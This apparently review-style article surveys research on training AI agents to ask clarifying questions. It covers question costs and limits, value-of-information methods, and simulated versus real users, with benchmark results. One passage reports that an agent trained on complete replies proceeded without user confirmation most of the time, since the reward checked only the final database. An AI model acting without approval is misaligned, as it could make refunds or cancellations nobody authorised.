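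In MultiWOZ 2.4, an assistant has to collect the details of a task, such as a booking, over several turns. Training raised Qwen's success rate from 11.4 to 24.7 percent and Gemma's from 15.1 to 17.8 percent, while GPT-5.4's rate was 39.9 percent. An agent can fail these tasks for reasons unrelated to its questions, so the success rate is a less direct measure of asking.

Training a model for one kind of collaboration may also do little to prepare it for another. Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested a Llama model trained with an earlier method, CollabLLM, on document editing, code and mathematics with simulated users. It asked in 3.2 percent of cases when the goal was missing and 4.4 percent when most of the details were missing too, compared with 0.8 and 1.2 percent for the original model. DialogGRPO raised the same Llama model's rates to 76.6 and 82.0 percent.

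### Learning to experiment from recordings

An agent can sometimes learn to gather information without practising it. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents only on recordings of an expert, then let them act for themselves. The recordings included experiments on the environment, which provide information as questions to a person would.

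In the simplest task, five variables, A to E, affected one another in ways that changed from episode to episode. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed the effects on the others. It then learned which variable to maximize and chose the best action from what it had observed. The agent learned to copy these actions. D never affected E in training, but strongly affected it in the test. The agent still earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the best strategy more often than simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value.

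In another version, only five of ten variables mattered in any episode, and a cue showed the agent which five. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations it had never seen in training.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model that had learned only to predict text. It had to change objects and check the results to find out whether color, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. In the prompt's four worked examples, the answer was always one of the same two properties. Chinchilla could still work out when the answer was the third property, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Explanations also helped agents that learned a visual version of the task from recordings.

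These results depend on the recordings, which showed the agents experiments, their outcomes, and how the expert used them. Recordings of a clerk who receives only complete requests would contain nothing similar. In the five-variable task, the agent also had a fixed number of steps reserved for experiments, so it learned what to try and how to use the result but never had to decide whether an experiment was worth running. HiL-Bench also requires an agent to notice that something is missing and to interrupt its work.

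Lampinen and colleagues expect agents that also train by acting to develop more robust strategies than agents that only watch. Their tasks involved only a few variables and simple actions. They mention an earlier study in which agents trained to copy recordings did poorly at a similar kind of causal learning.

### Did training make the models reluctant?

Zhang, Bao and colleagues suspect that models rarely ask questions because post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, consists mostly of single exchanges and rewards direct answers. The argument about complete tasks makes this plausible. But the researchers tested finished models, most of which come from companies that don't publish their full training data and rewards. The models might also rarely ask because they never learned when to, or because their developers decided that users dislike being questioned.

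HiL-Bench has the same limitation, because its three conditions change the test but not the training. GPT-5.5 finds twice as many of the gaps in coding tasks as GPT-5.4, so something OpenAI changed between the two models probably matters, but the scores aren't enough to identify it.

The training experiments do allow a comparison between versions of one model. They show that practice at asking can make a model that rarely asked ask more, in Qwen's case without many needless questions, but they don't show why it rarely asked before. To test the proposed cause, researchers could take a text predictor that hasn't been through post-training and train two copies on the same tasks. One copy would always receive complete instructions, and the other would sometimes have to ask for missing details. If the first copy then asked less than both the second copy and the original predictor on tasks with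 missing details, training on complete tasks would have suppressed asking. If it asked less than the second copy but no less than the original, it would only have missed the chance to learn to ask.

The closest existing evidence is about tools. Yin and colleagues trained a model only on tasks that required a tool, and it learned to call one too readily, which is the opposite of failing to ask.

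## What happens when questions are limited or cost more than in training?

An agent that asks the right number of questions under one penalty per question may ask too many or too few under another. If its questions are limited, it should also ask the most useful ones first, which it may have had no reason to learn. Few experiments change these rules between training and test. In the closest experiment, one model was trained with users who answered everything and another with users who lost patience. The two did about equally well when tested with impatient users. When the models could choose when to stop asking, both tended to stop too soon.

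### When a question is worth its price

Let *p*₀ be an agent's chance of success without the answer to a question and *p*₁ its chance with the answer. With the film bot's rewards of +1 for success and −1 for failure, and a price of *c* per question, the earlier rule is to ask only if

*c* < 2(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

If *p*₀ is 0.6 and *p*₁ is 0.9, the threshold is 0.6. Acting at once earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If each question deducts 0.2 from the reward during training, asking earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the agent learns to ask. If the deduction then rises to 1 and the agent keeps asking, it earns −0.2, whereas acting at once would still earn 0.2. The mismatch loss is 0.4 per task, but a test that counted only right answers would miss it because the agent still gets 90 percent of its tasks right.

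A smaller rise causes no mismatch loss. At a price of 0.5, asking earns 0.3, which is less than before but still more than acting at once, so an agent trained at that price would also ask. Above the threshold, the loss equals the price minus the threshold. The reverse change can cause as large a loss. An agent trained at a price of 1 learns not to ask, so if the price falls to 0.2, it earns 0.2 when it could have earned 0.6.

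Some requests are less clear than others, so the penalty at which a question stops being worth asking varies by request. As the penalty rises, a well-adapted agent drops its least useful questions first. Li and colleagues' film bots also asked less under higher penalties, but each had trained with the same penalty it faced in testing.

### What a limit adds

When each question reduces the agent's reward but there is no limit on questions, the agent can often judge each one separately. Under a limit, asking one question can mean giving up another. Suppose knowing the date would raise the restaurant assistant's expected reward by 0.5, knowing about diets would raise it by 0.25, and knowing whether the user needs parking would raise it by 0.05. With no penalty or limit, the assistant can ask all three in any order. If the user will answer only one, an assistant that starts with parking gains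 0.05 instead of 0.5.

An agent that doesn't know how many questions it can ask should usually start with the most valuable one, since it may not get to ask another. But a question's value can depend on the questions that follow. Learning that someone has an allergy may help little until the agent also learns which foods to avoid.

### Patient and impatient users

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, studied image generation when the number of questions is limited. They used a language model to split detailed descriptions of photographs into at least 20 details each. They hid 1 to 15 of these details and had a model turn the rest into a request. One request mentioned a yellow caution sign on a pole but left out the black horse and buggy pictured on it.

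The assistant, based on the language model Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who had the full description. It then wrote its own description for an image generator, and its reward was the share of hidden details that this description contained.

A patient user answered every question. An impatient user answered only *p* questions, where *p* was drawn at random. If the assistant could ask at most *B* questions, the chance that the user answered no more than *b* of them was

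Pr(*p* ≤ *b*) = (*b*/*B*)^1.5.

Such a user answers about two thirds of the allowed questions on average. The researchers trained one copy of the assistant with patient users and another with impatient ones. In training, each copy had to ask one question per hidden detail unless the user stopped first, so neither practised deciding when to stop asking.

Some tests kept this fixed number of questions. In others, the assistant decided before each question whether to continue, and could ask up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details. It was never told how many details were hidden or how many questions it could ask. The table gives the percentage of hidden details recovered, rounded to whole numbers because some values were calculated from the reported differences between models.

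| Test | Original model | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 15 | 14 | 18 |
| Fixed number, patient user | 28 | 78 | 76 |
| Fixed number, impatient user | 28 | 69 | 66 |
| Free to stop, patient user | 12 | 70 | 63 |
| Free to stop, impatient user | 13 | 62 | 58 |

Training helped the assistant greatly when it could ask questions and hardly at all when it couldn't, so the improvement came from asking better questions, not from guessing better.

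When tested with impatient users, the copy of the assistant trained with impatient users recovered slightly fewer details than the copy trained with patient users, by three or four points. The researchers had expected training with impatient users to teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first. One possible reason for the result is that the reward counted every hidden detail equally, so the order of the questions mattered less than in the restaurant example. Another is that the impatient users gave their copy fewer answers to learn from. The gap may also be due to chance, since each copy came from a single training run and the test used only 78 photographs.

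Both copies recovered fewer details when they were free to stop. With patient users, the patient-trained copy asked 1.9 fewer questions than in the fixed test and recovered 8 points less, while the impatient-trained copy asked 4.8 fewer and recovered 13 points less. With impatient users, the number of answered questions fell by 0.5 for the patient-trained copy and 2.3 for the impatient-trained copy, though the 0.5 drop could easily be chance.

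Pranav M R and colleagues conclude that both copies ask too little, which is true by their measure, but that measure has no penalty for asking. In the fixed test, the patient-trained copy's questions were worth about 7.6 points each on average, while the ones it skipped when free to stop were worth roughly 4.5. It mostly skipped questions of below-average value, which would have been the right choice if the penalty for asking were high enough.

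Training with a fixed number of questions may not have caused the early stopping. The original model rarely asked questions when it had the choice, and both trained copies asked much more. Training may have only partly corrected the original model's tendency to ask few questions. A third copy, trained to decide when to stop, would have shown how much the change of rules hurt the other two.

The trained copies also learned to get more from each question. The simulated user was supposed to reveal one detail at a time, but 31 percent of its replies to the patient-trained copy contained at least two hidden details. That copy's questions tended to name a broad topic, such as the background, and training made questions 22 to 37 words longer in the fixed tests. Long, broad questions help when the number of questions is limited, but they would be less worthwhile if the penalty for asking depended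 on how much the user had to read and write.

The researchers then tested the original model and the patient-trained copy with 76 people. Each participant wrote requests to recreate photographs, and could answer up to 15 questions per photograph or stop at any time. They answered an average of 2.8 questions with the trained copy and 4.9 with the original, but the trained copy's questions improved the match between the image and the photograph about twice as much, by 0.0160 compared with 0.0085 on a similarity scale where a perfect match scores 1. Participants finished in 440 seconds with the trained copy and 534 with the original, although conversations with the trained copy contained more words.

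A model trained with users who never gave up was still useful to people who stopped after about three questions. Its advantage was clear when people answered three to five questions, but not when they answered none or one. Participants chose when to stop, so those who answered one question may have differed in other ways from those who answered four.

### When more questions make the result worse

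Raising the limit on questions can sometimes hurt an agent, as *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* reports for simulated customer service. A higher limit wouldn't hurt an agent that used questions perfectly, because it could leave the extra ones unasked.

They gave a customer-service agent a separate helper, the clarifier, built on a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. After each of the agent's tool calls, the clarifier decided whether to ask the customer something. Its reward was the information gain, which measures how much an exchange raises the probability that the model gives to the customer's true goal:

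*R* = (1/*L*) × [log *P*(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log *P*(goal | conversation)].

*L* is the length of the goal in tokens, the small units of text that the model reads. Not asking earns zero. In one conversation, a customer wanted to exchange some trainers. Asking how she wanted to pay earned 0.65, because her reply included a gift card number. Asking her to confirm that she wanted the exchange earned −0.05, because she only repeated what she had already told the agent.

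The clarifier trained on conversations with a shop and was tested on 115 other shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table gives success rates, all with the same agent.

| Clarifier | Shop | Airline | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on another model's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

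Both kinds of training worked equally well in the shop, but only training on information gain also helped with the airline. The differences are small, and a single airline task is worth two percentage points. More persuasively, the clarifier improved the results of all five agents the researchers tried, in both the shop and the airline, raising their average success from 23.6 to 27.3 percent. But some of this improvement didn't require training. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, a larger, untrained clarifier raised airline success by 10 points, compared with 12 for the trained one.

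The researchers also varied the maximum number of questions. Average success rose from about 15 percent with no questions to over 21 percent at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell, most clearly for the airline. A limit of two brought no improvement, and most of the gain came between limits of 6 and 16. These runs generated the clarifier's questions differently from the main tests, so their success rates can't be compared with those in the table. The best limit is also uncertain because there were so few tasks.

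The researchers suggest that needless exchanges distract the agent. The clarifier couldn't learn to avoid this from its reward, which measured what the model learned from each exchange but not what the agent did afterwards. The reward also didn't penalize exchanges, so the clarifier couldn't learn when a small gain in information wasn't worth the customer's time.

### One question or three

A limit can also change which model looks best. In *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed important details from 518 queries based on real searches on Baidu, a Chinese search engine. In their example, a user who wants the best universities in Europe for a master's degree in AI asks only for the best universities for AI.

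Each of seven models had to ask one, two or three questions about a vague query. A simulated user answered only with information stated in the full version of the query, and otherwise replied "unknown". Another model used the answers to rewrite the vague query, and a search agent researched the rewritten query. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how many of the important facts found with the full query also appeared in the new result. Without questions, the score was 19.4.

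| Model | One question | Two questions | Three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 26.5 | 27.1 | 26.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.9 | 26.9 | 27.1 |
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo | 23.5 | 26.4 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.2 | 26.6 | 26.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 22.7 | 25.6 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 |

GPT-5.2 fell from first place with one question to sixth with three, while Baidu's own model, ERNIE, rose from fourth to first. GPT-5.2's score hardly changed, but the other models caught up, and with three questions all except ERNIE scored within a point of one another. The change in ranking mostly means that these models differ more in how well they choose one question than in how well they choose three.

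When models could ask only one question, between 60 and 70 percent of the replies were "unknown". Depending on the model, between 75 and 87 percent of questions that asked only about location got no usable answer. Gemini asked about location in half of its questions. This habit is most harmful when a model gets only one question, because it can't recover by asking another.

Huang and colleagues attribute the gains from extra questions mainly to a better chance of getting at least one usable answer. That fits the improvement most models made between one question and two, but it doesn't explain ERNIE's lead with three. GPT-5.2 got at least one usable answer in 81 percent of three-question cases and ERNIE in only 61 percent, yet ERNIE scored higher. The answers ERNIE received may have been more useful. ERNIE may also have had an advantage because it played the user, rewrote the queries and judged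 the results for every model. The researchers tried other judges only with one question, where GPT-5.2 stayed ahead of ERNIE, so ERNIE's first place with three questions needs an independent check.

### Working out a question's value at test time

Developers can train an agent under many question budgets, or have it estimate the value of each question when the situation arises, so that it doesn't have to rely on a habit it learned under one penalty for asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach with REVOIR, a method that requires no extra training.

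The version of REVOIR for answering ambiguous questions first has a language model list five things the user might mean and weight each by how well it fits the conversation. The model then drafts an answer and scores it against each meaning. The value of acting now is the weighted average of these scores, minus a penalty for the effort of reading the answer.

The model then proposes five questions. For each one, it imagines the user's reply under every possible meaning, updates the weights, drafts the answer it would give next and scores that answer. The value of asking is

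*V*(ask) = average score after the reply − cost of the question, the reply and the final answer.

REVOIR asks the best of the five questions if asking it has a higher value than acting now. In the earlier example, it would compare 0.8 − *c* with 0.2. If a developer raised *c* from 0.2 to 1, the value of asking would drop from 0.6 to −0.2, and REVOIR would stop asking immediately.

The researchers used word budgets to set the penalty for long messages. A message has no penalty up to a certain length, and the penalty then rises to 1 at twice that length. They tested several budgets with Llama-3.1-8B on CondAmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions. In one version of the test, the assistant's first answer was final, while in the other the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. Scores run from 0 to 1.

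| Free words for assistant and user | Questions, answer final | Score | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.564 |
| 200 and 100 | 4.0 | 0.544 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.562 |
| 400 and 200 | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.562 |

REVOIR asked more when the penalty per word was lower and less when the user could correct it later. Except at the smallest budget, it needed fewer questions and corrections in total when corrections were possible. When the answer was final, asking 5.6 questions instead of 1.9 raised the score by only 0.016, while answering without any questions scored 0.495.

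A variant that tried to reduce uncertainty, without estimating whether this would improve the answer, asked 9.1 questions at the largest budget and scored 0.536. The highest score with a final answer, 0.564, came from a simpler method that generated 20 attempts at each turn and followed the majority on whether to ask. That method processed about 74,000 tokens per task, compared with at most 21,500 for REVOIR. REVOIR still required much more computation than a single attempt, which used 2,600 tokens and scored 0.541.

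Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compared REVOIR with a learned asking policy in ADAPT, a simulation in which an agent cooks for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 percent of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied about 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions. But the trained model wasn't penalized for asking questions during training, and REVOIR's penalty was close to zero. The comparison shows that calculating a question's value can work better than one learned policy, but it doesn't show how either method performs when the penalty rises.

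An assistant can also handle an ambiguous request by covering several interpretations in one answer. On CondAmbigQA, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering directly, with more than minimal reasoning, than any of the methods that asked questions with the same model. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. The scoring didn't penalize the longer answer. In terms of the threshold, such an answer raises *p*₀, which makes a question less valuable. This works for facts, but not for tasks like booking a restaurant, where the assistant has to choose one option.

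To use REVOIR, the developer or user has to set a penalty for reading and writing, and the language model has to estimate what the user might mean, how she would reply and how satisfied she would be with each answer. If corrections are possible, REVOIR also has to estimate how likely she is to make one, which it approximates as one minus the weight of the most likely meaning. Errors in any of these estimates can make a question look more or less valuable than it is.

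The researchers tested one such error by having the simulated user dismiss a fifth of the assistant's questions, which REVOIR didn't account for. When the first answer was final, REVOIR still scored highest with both Llama models they tried. They haven't tested it in live conversations with people.

REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. It may never ask whether anyone has an allergy if the answer becomes useful only after a second question about which foods to avoid. If the user will answer only three questions, REVOIR doesn't plan which three to ask as a set.

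## What happens when the person answering differs from the one in training?

An agent may be able to ask questions as freely as it did in training but get its answers from someone else. Developers usually train agents with simulated users and then release them to people, who often give less information and lose patience sooner. When researchers removed sentences from a simulated user's replies, the booking completion rate of agents trained on full replies fell by about 11 percentage points. In the most direct comparison, agents trained on the shortened replies did no better, so most of this loss came from the missing information. The choice of simulator can still matter. Participants in a 283-person study preferred an assistant trained with a simulator built from real users' messages to one trained with a language model that was only told to play a user.

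### How developers build a simulated user

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of conversations. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to make bookings, and a single training run could use 120 rounds of 64 conversations, or 7,680 in all. Crowd workers can write such dialogues, as they did for Li and colleagues. But an agent's questions change as it learns, so people would have to answer new ones in every round, whereas a program can answer them cheaply and at any hour.

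A typical simulator is a language model with a hidden goal and instructions for playing a user. For the restaurant assistant, the goal might be a table for four on Friday, with one vegetarian in the party. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) took its goals from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and OpenAI's models. A language model summarized what each person had wanted, and the simulator received this summary but the assistant didn't.

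Suh and colleagues built three role-playing simulators. The simplest had only the goal and an instruction to act as a human user without giving too much detail. The second began each conversation with a real person's first message. The third also had a persona, such as an impatient user who expects short answers. For a fourth simulator, the researchers fine-tuned the language model, training it further on messages that people had typed in WildChat to predict what a user would write next. In every case, the simulator and the assistant each sent up to five messages, and two other language models scored the conversation to provide the assistant's reward.

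### What an agent can come to rely on

Simulated users tend to answer immediately, completely, politely and truthfully, and an asking policy can come to depend on each of these habits. If every user who hears "Which evening, and does anyone have dietary needs?" answers both parts, the restaurant assistant never has to check that it got both. If users always correct it gently, it gets no practice with an angry user. If they never make mistakes, it has no reason to compare an answer with what it already knows. The always-helped kitchen robot, for instance, did worse when its teacher made mistakes.

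An agent that gets immediate answers in training can underestimate how much delay a question causes. Each question usually uses one turn in training, however long a person would take to answer it. The assistant might therefore learn to stop and ask about parking, even though a real user could be in a meeting for the next hour and someone else might book the last table in the meantime. This is an inference from how turns are counted in training, not an experimental result.

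Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how simulated users differ from people. They used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers of a shop and an airline. In total, 451 people played the customers, with three people for each task, and 31 simulators then played the same customers with the same agent. The comparison covered four dimensions:

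- **Communication style.** People wrote short messages in 29.0 percent of their turns and GPT-4o in 1.0 percent. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its turns and people in 15.3 percent.
- **Information.** Simulators often gave a name, an email address and an order number all at once, where a person might only say that she needed help with a return.
- **Clarification.** GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6 percent of its turns, twice as often as people. UserLM-8B, a model fine-tuned on real users' messages, did so in only 3.0 percent.
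- **Reaction to errors.** People used more accusatory language. GPT-4o more often changed its approach, for example by offering an email address instead. These counts include every turn, so they don't show how users react to a particular mistake.

For each behaviour, Zhou and colleagues compared the simulator's average *M* with the human average *H*:

similarity = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*)/(*M* + *H*).

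GPT-4o's politeness scores 48 out of 100 by this formula. An overall index combines the four dimensions with measures of whether the agent succeeded as often as with people and whether the simulator rated the agent as people did. The best simulator, based on DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Because the formula compares averages, a simulator could match people's average politeness by playing the same moderately polite customer every time, although real customers vary.

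The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators. Zhou and colleagues conclude that most general-purpose simulators make the tasks easier. That is plausible, but people may also have failed to follow their instructions. The benchmark's automatic check requires the final database to match the expected one exactly, so a participant who forgets which card her refund should go to can cause a failure even if the agent does everything she asks. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed the check.

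The agent did worse with the four simulators fine-tuned for user simulation or humanlike behaviour than with people. The researchers attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions. Similar trouble among people could have lowered the agent's score with them too.

### When part of each reply goes missing

People and simulators differ in many ways at once, so we can't tell from Zhou and colleagues' comparison which difference matters most. Bao and colleagues changed only how much of each reply reached the agent. They split the simulated user's replies into sentences and replaced each one with the marker "inaudible" at a probability of 0, 0.2 or 0.4. The user's opening message always arrived intact. The simulator still had its own full replies, with no indication of what the agent had missed.

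In one example, a customer wants to return a water bottle and gives the order number, but the agent receives only the sentences before and after the one containing the number. The agent has to ask again or find the order through the customer's account.

Bao and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 2 billion (2B) and 4 billion (4B) parameters. They compared their own method, STAGPO, with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method in which a model attempts the same task several times and learns from the attempts that scored above average. STAGPO first has the model imitate 33 of its own successful dialogues. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in ToolWOZ, a benchmark of restaurant, hotel, train and attraction bookings. "Masked" means each sentence had a 40 percent chance of being lost.

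| Model and method | Trained on full replies, tested on full | Trained on full, tested on masked | Trained on masked, tested on full | Trained on masked, tested on masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GRPO | 74.9 | 63.7 | 71.2 | 62.1 |
| 2B, GRPO after imitation | 75.8 | 67.1 | 70.5 | 62.5 |
| 2B, STAGPO | 82.3 | 72.9 | 84.1 | 76.8 |
| 4B, GRPO | 85.5 | 74.6 | 85.9 | 74.8 |
| 4B, GRPO after imitation | 87.9 | 80.6 | 85.6 | 77.2 |
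| 4B, STAGPO | 88.1 | 80.8 | 87.1 | 81.5 |

When models trained with plain GRPO on full replies were tested on masked ones, the 2B model's score fell by 11.2 points and the 4B model's by 10.9. The 4B copy trained on masked replies scored only 0.2 points higher on them than the copy trained on full replies, so missing information accounts for 10.7 points of the 4B model's drop and the mismatch between training and testing for almost none. The 2B copy trained on masked replies scored 1.6 points lower on them than the 2B copy trained on full replies.

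The 2B result is less certain. In another set of runs with different training settings, GRPO trained and tested on masked replies averaged 72.0, with individual runs ranging from 69.1 to 75.2. That average is 8.3 points above the 63.7 in the table, but the mismatch in replies may not account for all of the gap because the training settings also differed.

The contrast with the film bot may come from how much help the agents still had. The film bot lost all of the teacher's replies, whereas Bao and colleagues' agents still received more than half of the user's sentences and could ask for the rest again.

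Asking more often did little to help. An instruction warning that replies might be incomplete made the agent ask five times as often after a masked turn, but success changed by less than two points. The researchers also copied 150 conversations at a point where masking seemed to have removed something important, and continued each conversation in several ways. Restoring the lost reply raised the reward by 11.0 points, and a single request to repeat it recovered 41 percent of that gain. Asking after every masked reply recovered only 12 percent. A later check found that some of the 150 conversations had been mislabelled. In the 105 with correct labels, the single request recovered 25 percent.

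Training with full replies did make the agent more likely to act without confirmation, which the success rates don't show. In τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench, Bao and colleagues masked the user's "yes" when the agent asked for confirmation. The untrained 4B model asked again 74 percent of the time and went ahead 18 percent of the time. After training with users whose replies arrived in full, it went ahead 78 percent of the time. The reward depended only on the final database, so the agent lost no reward by going ahead without an answer. With real customers, the same habit could lead to a refund or cancellation that nobody had approved.

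### How STAGPO gives credit to a single turn

GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so if an agent asks a useful question but fails the task for another reason, training discourages the question too. STAGPO (State-Grouped Policy Optimization) is meant to separate good turns from bad ones by comparing what the agent did in the same situation across different attempts.

Before each action, the agent writes a note, hidden from the user, about what the task needs, what information is still missing, and what its latest tool calls returned. The software reduces the note to a short key that gives the kind of booking, the next action, which details the agent knows, and the result of the last tool call. Turns with the same key form a group if they come from at least three of the eight attempts at a task.

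Let *R* be an attempt's reward, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all eight attempts. If *k* turns remain, STAGPO calculates a discounted reward *G* = 0.95^*k* × *R*, which is higher when success comes sooner. The credit for a turn in a group is

(*R* − μ)/σ + (*G* − average *G* in the group)/σ.

GRPO uses only the first term. STAGPO also limits the second to between −3 and 3.

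Suppose that four of eight attempts to book a restaurant succeed, so μ and σ are both 0.5. Three attempts reach a point where the agent knows the area, the cuisine and the party size but not the day. Two ask for the day and finish the booking, one three turns later and the other five. The third tries to book without the day and never completes the booking. Their values of *G* are 0.857, 0.774 and 0, which average 0.544. GRPO would give these turns credits of 1, 1 and −1, while STAGPO gives them 1.63, 1.46 and −2.09.

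The note doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, because turns from attempts that contain the same mistake still end up in the same group. The researchers had earlier tried rewarding accurate notes directly, but accuracy was almost unrelated to success.

STAGPO helped the 2B model most. After the same imitation stage, the 2B model trained and tested on masked replies completed 76.8 percent of tasks with STAGPO and 62.5 percent with GRPO. Bao and colleagues ran each version three times, and STAGPO's worst run beat GRPO's best. Training on masked replies also became worthwhile with STAGPO. It raised the 2B model's score on those replies from 72.9 to 76.8 percent without lowering its score on full replies.

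The evidence for the 4B model is weaker because it comes from single runs. When training used full replies and testing used masked ones, STAGPO beat plain GRPO by 6.2 points, but its lead over GRPO with a prior imitation stage was only 0.2 points. The imitation stage therefore explains nearly all of that improvement. When training used masked replies, STAGPO led GRPO with prior imitation by 4.3 points.

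Masking sentences also doesn't match how users usually leave out information. The marker shows the agent exactly where something is missing, whereas a person who forgets to mention an allergy gives no sign of the omission. Bao and colleagues didn't test their agents with real users, or with simulated users who gave wrong information.

### A different simulator in the test

Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators, then tested every copy with all of those simulators. The table gives the scores, from 0 to 100, for the untrained assistant and three of the trained copies. The last row uses a second fine-tuned simulator, which was built from later conversations with other AI models and was not used in training.

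| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Trained with simplest role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

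The loss from a mismatch depended on the direction of the change. When tested with the fine-tuned simulator, the copy trained with the simplest role-play scored 9.6 points lower than the copy trained with that simulator. Personas closed much of this gap, but not all of it. The reverse change caused no loss, as the copy trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 with the simplest role-play, slightly more than the copy trained with that role-play.

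The gap also widened as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator went on. Suh and colleagues compare this to how errors accumulate in imitation learning, because the copy trained with role-play hadn't practised responding to such follow-up messages.

These scores come from language models that rate conversations, so the researchers also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that stop just before the assistant's last reply. Other language models checked each new reply against a list of requirements. The copy trained with the simplest role-play beat the untrained assistant in 55.4 percent of comparisons, and the copy trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat it in 68.4 percent. Using a larger language model made the fine-tuned simulator a better training partner but did not clearly improve role-play with personas.

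Agents may do better when tested with the same user simulator they trained with, but this advantage may disappear with more training. In a small preliminary experiment, Bao and colleagues trained one agent with a 20-billion-parameter model simulating the user and another with a 120-billion-parameter model. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better than the other when tested with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, neither agent had this advantage. The experiment used 34 test tasks and one training run for each agent, so both the early advantage and its disappearance could be due to chance.

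### Generating more varied users

Rewriting a simulator's instructions to make it more realistic may improve one behaviour but worsen another. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours became more humanlike, but the simulator's overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) automates the search for better instructions. Its method, Persona Policies, uses a program that prompts a language model to propose several users for each task, who share a goal but differ in traits such as terseness, skepticism, frustration and ambiguity. A second step turns each proposal into detailed instructions for the simulator. The simulator then talks to an agent, and the software takes 19 measurements of the simulator's side of the conversation, such as words per turn and how often it asks for clarification.

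Each version of the program receives the score

λ₁ × human-likeness + λ₂ × coverage,

where the two weights add up to 1. Human-likeness is the average probability, according to a separate classifier, that the measurements came from a person. Coverage is high when every real user has a similar simulated one nearby and every simulated user has a similar real one. This penalizes a set of personas that are all believable in the same way, which an average can't detect. After each round, a language model reads the scores and some of the conversations and edits the program's code.

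One of the resulting instructions told the simulator to leave the order number out of its first message, and another told it to answer only one of the agent's requests at a time. In a test with 16 human judges and 87 conversations about shop orders, the judges didn't know which users were real. They labelled users generated with such instructions human 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 80.0 percent for real people and 46.5 percent for the standard simulator.

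The researchers then gave two copies of Google's Gemma-4-31B model the same amount of training in imitating successful customer-service conversations. One copy saw only conversations with the standard simulator, while the other saw a mixture that included the generated personas. Both then faced simulated users that other researchers had designed to be skeptical, incoherent, impatient or confused. The copy trained on the mixture had a higher success rate, by a relative 17 percent on shop tasks and 8 percent on shop and airline tasks combined.

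### Tests with real people

An early experiment showed that an agent trained only with a simulated partner could help people. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained pairs of agents to collect either lemons or plums on a grid of 25 squares. One agent, the principal, knew which fruit to collect, and the other, the assistant, had to work it out by watching the principal move. Both earned the same reward, so the assistant benefited from learning quickly and the principal from making its moves easy to interpret.

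After training, ten people took the principal's place. They scored an average of 4.2 with an assistant and 3.8 alone. The trained pairs scored 4.6, compared with 3.9 for an agent working alone, so the assistant raised people's scores by a little over half as much as it raised the simulated partner's.

In a separate experiment, the assistant learned to ask questions without words by moving to where the principal could see it. The principal stepped towards an object only if it was worth collecting. Woodward and colleagues tested this exchange only between agents. They also warn that partners who train together can become too used to each other. In another of their experiments, both agents tended to start in the same direction, but that direction varied between training runs, so an assistant from one pair was less compatible with a principal from another.

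That study shows that skills can transfer to people, but it doesn't show whether a different training partner would have worked better. Suh and colleagues compared training partners directly. Their 283 participants wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. At each of at least five turns, they chose which of two assistants' replies they preferred.

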